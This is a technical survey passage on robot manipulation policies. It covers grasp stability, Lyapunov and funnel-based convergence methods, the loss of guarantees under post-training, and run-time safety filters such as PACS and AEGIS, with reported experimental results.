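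Simulation removes this risk and allows far more practice. With He and Deng's settings, each policy makes about 39 million decisions in training, which is about 180 hours at 60 decisions a second. Their policy also receives the exact contact force and the exact position of the hole, both of which a real robot would have to estimate. In a stiff contact, an error of half a millimetre produces 10 N of force, so a policy that stays within the limit in simulation needs to be tested again on the real arm with a force sensor.

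## Stability of grasps, held objects and motion

In manipulation, stability has three meanings. A grasp is stable if the object does not slip between the fingers, and a carried object is stable if it does not tip or spill. A motion is stable if the robot returns to its course after a disturbance. A robot can achieve one kind of stability without the others. For example, an arm that returns smoothly to its path may still drop a heavy carton.

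### What a cost on one action chunk can capture

Tipping is the easiest to write as a safety cost. If the object sits firmly in the gripper, its tilt θ follows from the joint angles. A cost such as max(0, θ − 15°)² then has a usable gradient above 15°, the tilt limit in SafeVLA-Bench. For an object standing on a tray, acceleration matters too. A glass with a base radius of 3 cm and its centre of mass 8 cm above the tray starts to tip when the tray accelerates sideways at more than 3/8 of gravity, about 3.7 m/s², unless it slides first. The planned positions in an action chunk determine the tray's acceleration, provided the arm follows them.

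Slip depends on things a camera cannot see. Two fingers that each press with force N hold an object of mass m as long as

2μN ≥ m(g + a),

where μ is the friction coefficient, g is gravity and a is the upward acceleration. With μ = 0.5, a 250 g can needs about 2.5 N per finger when still, and a 700 g can needs almost 7 N. A simulator can supply mass and friction as privileged state for a training cost, but the deployed policy has to infer them from touch or grip everything hard. A learned predictor could also provide the cost. Nakahara, Buvailik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability*, trained one on 10,000 grasps of 200 objects to predict before lifting whether a grasp will hold. They used it on a real robot to decide when to regrasp, and the lifts that went ahead succeeded 10.5 percentage points more often than with a predictor that had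 no touch input.

A cost function on a single action chunk cannot capture recovery from a disturbance, because recovery depends on what the policy does next from the disturbed state. An ordinary policy does not respond until the chunk ends. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (Lauzier, Girard and Ferland, 2025) therefore analyses the policy and the robot together. It considers a robot that moves while denoising is still running, and derives a stability test from the variance of the demonstrations.

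### Training a grip for unknown loads

*VTLA-RL* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest case of post-training for stable grasps. It gave π0.5 images from fingertip touch sensors and added a target force for each finger to its actions. The policy first learned to imitate 30 real and 30 simulated demonstrations per task. Its action part was then trained with PPO in simulation, first with random object positions and then with random mass and friction as well. The table compares the result with two fixed-grip baselines in simulation, with 50 trials per condition.

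| Policy | Can: 150 / 200 / 250 g | Carton: 100 / 300 / 600 g |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle grip | 98 / 48 / 32% | 74 / 66 / 64% |
| Firm grip | 98 / 94 / 18% | 90 / 66 / 76% |
| VTLA-RL | 98 / 98 / 96% | 96 / 94 / 98% |

The firm grip did worse than the gentle one on the heaviest can, so pressing harder is not enough on its own. The baselines are different policies, so the table does not isolate the effect of post-training, although Wu, Li and colleagues also report higher success than before reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so the policy gets no reward if it drops the object but may still get the full reward if it crushes it.

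*GraspTune* (2026) instead leaves vision-based grasp selection unchanged and trains a residual controller that uses touch to shift the gripper into a more stable contact.

### Lyapunov functions, contraction and funnels

Control theory has tools for proving that a motion returns to its course after a deviation. Suppose a gripper is off course by a distance e, and the policy corrects a fraction k of that error at each step, leaving (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, an 8 mm error falls to 4 mm, then 2 mm, then 1 mm.

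A *Lyapunov function* is an error measure that is zero on the course, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Here we can use the size of the error, V = |e|. V halves at each step from any starting point, so the proof covers every initial error. If a steady disturbance adds 1 mm per step, the robot settles 2 mm off course, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2.

*Contraction* means that two motions of the robot get closer together over time. For example, if two copies of the robot start 4 mm apart, the gap shrinks to 2 mm and then 1 mm. The correct course doesn't have to be specified, but someone has to find a measure of distance in which the gaps shrink, which *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data* (2021) describes as often non-trivial.

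Requiring the error to fall at every step is too strict for many manipulation tasks. For example, a gripper may have to back away from a cup to get around its handle. A *funnel* lets the error rise temporarily, within limits. Suppose the error may rise by up to 50% during a chunk but must end at least 25% below its starting value. An error of 8 mm may then reach 12 mm but must end at 6 mm or less. After ten such chunks, the error is at most 8 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.45 mm, and it cannot exceed 0.68 mm during the next chunk.

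### Task Convergent Flow Matching

The choice of error measure matters as much as how the error decreases. *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) uses half the squared distance to a demonstration as its Lyapunov function and proves that the coordinates the robot controls directly converge to the demonstrated path. But a gripper can follow its path exactly while the block it was supposed to push is in the wrong place.

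*Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the error V on the objects. Its method corrects a pretrained flow policy at run time and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not post-training. For each chunk of actions, a search algorithm tries up to 30 batches of 20 starting noises. The policy turns each noise into a chunk, and a physics simulator predicts how V would change if the robot executed it. The search keeps the chunk that best fits the funnel, and the robot executes all of it before planning again.

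If V_k is the error before chunk k, the funnel caps V at (1 + d)V_k during the chunk and at (1 − γ)V_k at its end. When every chunk stays inside its funnel and the simulator predicts correctly, the error during chunk k is at most

(1 + d)(1 − γ)^k V_0.

The simulator gives V only at discrete times. Let g_1 and g_2 be the amounts by which V exceeds the funnel at two consecutive times, with negative values meaning it is inside. If this excess changes at a rate of at most L, then it is at most (g_1 + g_2 + LΔ)/2 during the interval Δ between them. Paiola and colleagues estimate L from nearby samples, so passing this check makes it very likely, but does not prove, that a chunk stays inside its funnel.

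They tested the method in simulation on pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), stacking three cubes, and placing two nuts on pegs. Each success rate in the table comes from 400 attempts.

| Requirement on each chunk | Push-T | Stacking | Two nuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 31.3% | 77.0% | 80.3% |
| Lower error at the end | 86.8% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Falling error throughout | 60.5% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
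| Funnel with constants fitted to demonstrations | 88.5% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Funnel predicted from the observation | 84.8% | 85.0% | 86.5% |

Most of the gain comes from requiring progress by the end of the chunk. Requiring the error to fall throughout did much worse on Push-T, where the robot often has to push the block away from the target to set up a better push. On that task, the predicted funnel reduced the largest loss of achieved progress in an attempt to an average of 22.9 points out of 100, compared with 28.3 under the end-of-chunk requirement, at a similar success rate. The funnel did not clearly reduce this loss on the other two tasks.

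The convergence result applies to little of what the robot did. With the most successful Push-T funnel, only 60.5% of executed chunks passed the check, because the robot executes the search's best candidate even when none passes. If passes were independent, a five-chunk run would satisfy the theorem's condition about 8% of the time. The theorem also does not show that a suitable chunk will exist at the next step.

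The method also depends on a good error measure. When Paiola and colleagues scored stacking only by the cubes' final positions, refinement lowered success from 77.0% to 63.0% with a fixed funnel and to 50.0% with a predicted one. A useful measure had to include the intermediate stages, such as lifting a cube before carrying it.

A stronger search is not always better either. In a separate Push-T comparison, removing the restriction that kept the starting noise at a typical magnitude raised the search's success rate from 86.5% to 96.0%, but it also raised the share of motions unlike the demonstrations from 11.3% to 34.1%. V has no term for collisions or force, so it would not detect a dangerous motion among them.

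Planning took 0.8 to 8.3 seconds per chunk, compared with 0.01 seconds for the base policy, and the scene has to stay still during planning. The search also needs exact object positions. In these tests, the same simulator predicted the outcome and executed the motion, so the predictions were perfect. Paiola and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the refined noise directly from the observation, which would turn the method into post-training, but they have not tested this.

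### Stability trained in from the start

*Tube Diffusion Policy* addresses the lack of feedback within a chunk. Xue, Rigo and colleagues (2026), in *Tube Diffusion Policy*, use denoising only for the first action. The same network then updates the action at every step, using fresh camera and touch readings. Its training target for the rate of change is

du*/dt − λ(u − u*),

where u is the current action, u* is the demonstrated one and λ > 0. The first term follows the demonstration and the second pulls the action back towards it.

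In simulation, the robot had to grasp a mustard bottle and hold it for three seconds. Diffusion Policy grasped the bottle in 44 of 50 attempts and held it in 30, while the new policy grasped it in 48 and held it in 44. Most of the improvement came from holding the bottle once grasped. On a real robot hand, the success rate rose from 60% to 96% for turning an object on a table and from 84% to 96% for opening a jar, with 25 attempts each.

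The accompanying proof is weaker than these results. It assumes that disturbances are bounded, that the policy's actions stay within a fixed distance of the demonstrated ones, and that each denoising step shrinks the accumulated error. It also assumes that the distance between the actual and demonstrated states shrinks by a factor L_x < 1 at each step if the robot applies the same actions in both. This last assumption bounds the error even without the denoising correction. If L_x is 0.9 and action errors and disturbances add at most 1 mm per step, the error cannot settle above 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 mm.

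Many manipulation tasks do not satisfy that condition. A block pushed 5 mm aside stays 5 mm aside under the same later actions, so L_x = 1. A bottle that has begun to topple moves further from its intended position. Even the moving point that Xue and colleagues use to illustrate their method has L_x = 1, so the experiments are better evidence for the policy than the theorem is.

*Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* provides stability of a different kind. Nazerian, Zhao and Pezeshki (2026), in *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching*, apply contraction to the generation of an action, not to the robot's motion. Valid actions often fill only a thin surface in the space of possible outputs. For example, most sets of nine numbers do not form a valid rotation matrix. As generation progresses from s = 0 (noise) to s = 1 (finished action), the sample x changes at the rate

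P w_θ(s, x) − α(s) r,

where r is the offset from the nearest valid action, w_θ is the network's output and P keeps only the part along the surface. The pull α(s) grows without limit as s approaches 1. In the simplest version, the remaining offset is proportional to 1 − s, so 1% is left at s = 0.99.

For a known surface, the proof requires the sample to stay where the nearest valid action is unique and varies smoothly. For an unknown surface, Nazerian and colleagues fit flat patches to the demonstrations and prove convergence to the patches, which may differ from the true surface. Success on Push-T with repeated disturbances rose from 74% to 82%, and success at placing a square nut on a peg rose from 60% to 72%. The networks were deliberately small, with fewer than a million parameters. None of this proves that the robot recovers from a push, because a valid action can still knock over a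 bottle.

In *Let the Dynamics Flow*, Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction. They make the robot's motion itself stable by restricting the learned velocities to those that satisfy a Lyapunov condition.

### Why a proof may not survive post-training

No published method appears to add a proven stability guarantee to a pretrained diffusion or flow manipulation policy by post-training. Existing methods improve recovery from errors through trial and error. For example, *REFINE-DP* (2026) uses DPPO to fine-tune a diffusion planner for a humanoid robot, because the pretrained planner did not account for execution errors that built up over long tasks. Randomised simulation makes the planner more robust but does not prove convergence.

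Fine-tuning can also remove a guarantee that the base policy already has. A Lyapunov proof requires V to fall from every state in some region under the policy's own actions, and changing the weights can alter those actions in all states at once. If fine-tuning changes k from 0.5 to 2.2 in the gripper example, each step multiplies the error by −1.2, so an 8 mm error becomes −9.6 mm and then 11.5 mm. An imitation loss would barely change if the demonstrations stay within 0.1 mm of the course, because the two policies' commands there differ by at most 0.17 mm. Training on the policy's own rollouts is safer in this respect because they contain larger errors, but they may still lack rare large disturbances.

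A stability guarantee has to be rechecked as training changes a policy's weights. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) starts from a controller with a known Lyapunov function and adds a network whose output is initially zero. Before each update, the method uses test rollouts to estimate which weight changes would preserve the Lyapunov condition, then applies the permitted change closest to the original update. The guarantee depends on estimated smoothness constants and on a chosen set of test scenarios representing the whole region. The method was demonstrated only on a regression problem and a point mass driven by a force.

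Other methods check stability after training. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026), a solver looks for a stability certificate with the weights fixed, and if it finds none, training resumes with an added penalty. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) retrains both the policy and a learned Lyapunov function on states where a monitor detects violations. Neither method is easy to apply to a policy like π0.5, which starts without a Lyapunov function and acts on camera images.

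Guarantees that do not depend on the learned weights are more likely to survive post-training. In Manifold-Stable Flow Matching, the pull towards valid actions is a fixed formula, so fine-tuning w_θ does not change it, and the guarantee remains valid as long as the proof's other conditions still hold. The funnel check in Task Convergent Flow Matching applies to each chunk, whichever policy generated it. The proof for Tube Diffusion Policy, however, assumes that the learned actions are accurate, which would need new evidence after every round of post-training.

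## Correcting actions at run time instead of retraining: PACS

Run-time filtering is the main alternative to post-training because a safety filter between the policy and the motors remains valid when the policy is trained further. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, developed PACS (path-consistent safety filtering) for diffusion and flow policies that work near people. PACS is unrelated to PACT. It changes only how fast the arm moves along the policy's intended path.

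### Braking on the intended path

The policy outputs an action chunk as a series of changes in joint angles. PACS adds these up into a list of arm positions and computes the fastest smooth motion through all of them that the joints can perform. While the arm follows this motion, PACS repeats a short check up to 1,000 times a second:

1. It reads the position of the person or moving object.
2. It takes the next short piece of the motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that stops the arm on the same path.
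3. It computes all the space that the arm could occupy during this time, and all the space that the person could reach.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, or the arm would be slow enough where they do, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The third step is *set-based reachability analysis*. It uses known bounds on motion and needs no training, unlike the learned safety value in ShieldVLA. Suppose a person's hand can move at up to 2 m/s, its measured position may be off by 1 cm, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to finish the next piece and stop. The hand could then be anywhere within 21 cm of its measured position. If the arm's path enters that region, the arm brakes. A slower arm needs less time to stop, which shrinks the region, so the arm can often continue at reduced speed.

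### Conditions of the guarantee

PACS enforces one of two rules from ISO/TS 15066. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the arm must be stationary whenever a person could touch it. Under *power and force limiting*, contact is allowed if the arm's kinetic energy is below a threshold. For contact with a hand, the threshold is 0.265 J if the hand can recoil and 0.014 J if the arm could clamp it. When the arm feeds a person with a fork, the threshold is 0.001 J because the fork could hit an eye. For a moving mass of 3 kg, these thresholds correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 3 cm/s. If soft tissue with a stiffness of 75 N/mm absorbed the full 0.265 J, the peak force would be about 200 N, below the 280 N limit for a brief impact on the hand.

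The proof works step by step from a safe starting state, showing that at every later moment the arm has a braking manoeuvre that has already passed the check. It holds only if errors in measuring the person's position stay within known bounds, so it does not cover a hand that the sensors miss. It also requires that the person moves no faster than assumed and that the arm follows its commands closely enough.

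A limit on kinetic energy also does not restrict how hard a slow-moving arm can press, since even an arm at rest, with no kinetic energy, can push hard. Braking cannot get the arm past a box that stays in its way, and Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

### Task success with PACS

In simulation, a diffusion policy had to lift a cube, move a can and put a square nut on a peg while a ball moved across the tabletop. The table gives success rates over 100 rollouts per task.

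| Control | Cube | Can | Nut | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS motion planning, braking off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, still when contact is possible | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The paper's headline result is that PACS improves task success by up to 68% over a reactive filter. That figure is in percentage points (72% versus 4%), and it compares PACS under the looser rule with a barrier function under the stricter one. Under the same rule, the gap is 65 points.

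Braking barely lowered the success rate, which had already fallen from 91% to 70% before any braking. Römer and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to small errors in converting gripper targets into joint angles. Planning a motion through the whole chunk was also important, since mean success was only 44% when PACS planned for one action at a time.

The real tests used a Franka arm, with 30 rollouts per row.

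| Task | Policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks beside a person | Diffusion Policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Take a block from a moving hand | Diffusion Policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Take a block from a moving hand | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Put a fork in a mouth | Diffusion Policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Every rollout broke a limit without PACS, and none did with it. The safe success rate was therefore zero without PACS and equal to the success rate with it. A violation here means the arm was moving too fast when contact was possible, not that it hit anyone. The feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a person took part only in a demonstration without measurements.

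### How swerving leads to unfamiliar states

The competing filter used a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive while the robot is clear of an obstacle, such as the distance between them. The filter executes the command closest to the policy's that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the arm is, the more slowly it may approach. With α = 10 per second, it may approach at 0.5 m/s from 5 cm away, but only at 0.1 m/s from 1 cm. Suppose the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards an obstacle 5 cm away and 0.2 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the first number to 0.5 and keeps the second, so the arm turns off its course. If the obstacle moves towards the arm, the rule can even force the arm to retreat.

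A detour of a few centimetres can put the gripper in a position absent from the demonstrations, which makes the next action chunk unreliable. Braking keeps the arm on the path the policy chose. It also changed little in what the real-robot policies observed, because they received images and joint angles but not speeds.

In the sorting task, 43% of rollouts succeeded with the barrier function and 80% with PACS, a gap too large to be due to chance. The recorded gripper paths support the explanation, because they show that the barrier function often pushed the gripper outside the region covered by the training data. When the policy recovered, it usually took a few seconds.

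### AEGIS: steering around a fixed obstacle

AEGIS, the filter introduced in *VLSA*, handles the stationary obstacles that PACS cannot get past. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates the object, depth cameras supply points on its surface, and AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and a barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

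On SafeLIBERO, AEGIS raised π0.5's share of collision-free rollouts from 17.1% to 68.9% and its task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose partly because the filter prevented collisions in which the robot knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target, which had happened often without it. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The researchers saw the filter lift the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy sometimes behaved erratically and did not return to the task.

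The accompanying theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the model identifies the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Yet 31% of rollouts ended in a collision. Sometimes the model identified the wrong object, the ellipsoid was misplaced or too small, or an unguarded part of the arm hit the obstacle.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran AEGIS with a different vision-language model and found a similar benefit. Collisions fell from 83% to 31%, and safe success rose from 15% to 50%. Agarwal's own filter also guards the wrist and forearm, which lowered collisions from 31% to 25% with everything else unchanged. But with this filter, the robot avoided the obstacle and then failed the task in 22% of rollouts, compared with 1.5% without a filter.

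That filter also tracks moving obstacles. Across six test conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, it reduced collisions from 66% to 27% and raised safe success from 29% to 50%. Agarwal reports these reductions as measurements, not guarantees, because the obstacle can move between updates. If no command satisfies every constraint, the system executes the policy's original action, whereas PACS always has an approved way to stop.

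The benefit also depends on the base policy, since AEGIS lowered the safe success rate of OpenVLA-OFT in the SafeDojo experiments.

### Computing costs

Checking a finished action takes little time. PACS takes 0.20 milliseconds per check on average, plus about 5 milliseconds to plan the motion for each new chunk. Agarwal's filter takes about 2 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor, where one call to π0.5 takes 177 milliseconds. Naming and locating the obstacle takes longer, about 1.6 seconds at the start of each episode, and uses as much energy as nine calls to the policy.

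Enforcing limits while the policy is still denoising can be far slower. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) compared such methods on a simulated arm that has to reach a target line without touching six pillars. After training, they enlarged one pillar and added limits on either side. The safe rates come from 100 rollouts.

| Method | Time per plan | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.22 s | 6% |
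| Projection onto the limits | 1.37 s | 77% |
| Gradient guidance | 6.6 s | 88% |
| SafeDiffuser | 18.9 s | 37% |
| DiRecT | 0.69 s | 100% |

Projection and SafeDiffuser, which uses barrier functions, impose the limits on partly denoised plans. Giaretta and colleagues argue that these noisy plans need not obey the limits, since the robot never executes them. Their method, DiRecT, predicts the finished plan at each of the later denoising steps, finds a nearby plan within the limits, and shifts the noisy plan by a matching amount. Bhattacharya and colleagues objected to judging a motion by its cost gradient, which DiRecT also avoids.

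The times depend heavily on the settings. SafeDiffuser used 256 denoising steps and the other methods used 32, which probably explains much of its delay. An action chunk in PACT's real-world tests lasted 0.8 seconds, so on this hardware only plain sampling and DiRecT would be fast enough. Longer plans take much more time to compute. In a maze that required plans of 384 steps, DiRecT took 18 seconds with one set of obstacles and 98 with another.

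### What each approach demands

A filter can enforce a new limit immediately. If someone puts a vase on the table, AEGIS needs only the vase's name and shape, while a post-trained policy that does not already avoid such objects needs new demonstrations or a new cost function, and another round of training. A filter can also enforce a limit at every step rather than on average.

Correcting actions at run time requires every robot to have its own sensing and computing to locate hazards, and Wu and colleagues point out that this burden grows with the number of robots. The safety guarantee also depends on how accurately the robot perceives those hazards, as the remaining collisions with AEGIS show.

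Filters such as PACS and AEGIS can slow or divert a motion, but they cannot train the robot to grasp a bottle at a better point. Neither limits grip force or the tilt of a held object. Correcting commands one at a time can also make the arm jitter, so Cui and colleagues apply the barrier condition to a whole action chunk.

### Training a policy to work with its filter

If a filter causes failures by pushing the robot into unfamiliar states, training can cover those states. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real Franka arm with an AEGIS-style filter. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. They fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on 50 ordinary demonstrations per task plus 150 more. The additional demonstrations followed either the usual path, varied paths with no obstacle in the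 way, or several routes around an obstacle. The table gives safe success rates over 20 rollouts.

| Extra demonstrations | Filter | Sponge: π0.5 / GR00T | Drawer: π0.5 / GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual path | No | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| Usual path | Yes | 5 / 40% | 5 / 40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65 / 75% | 75 / 70% |
| Routes around the obstacle | Yes | 75 / 75% | 90 / 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 rarely finished the task until its training data included other paths. When the demonstrations had varied paths but no hazard, safe success was still close to the best result in three of the four comparisons on the sponge and drawer tasks, allowing for the noise in 20 rollouts. The demonstrations could also come from different tasks. Training π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer gave 65% safe success on the drawer. ActSafeGuard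 also prepares a policy for its limits, but it does so by including the constraint layer in training rather than by changing the data.

The filter was still necessary after training. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of rollouts after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on routes around the obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, those rates fell to 50% and 35%.
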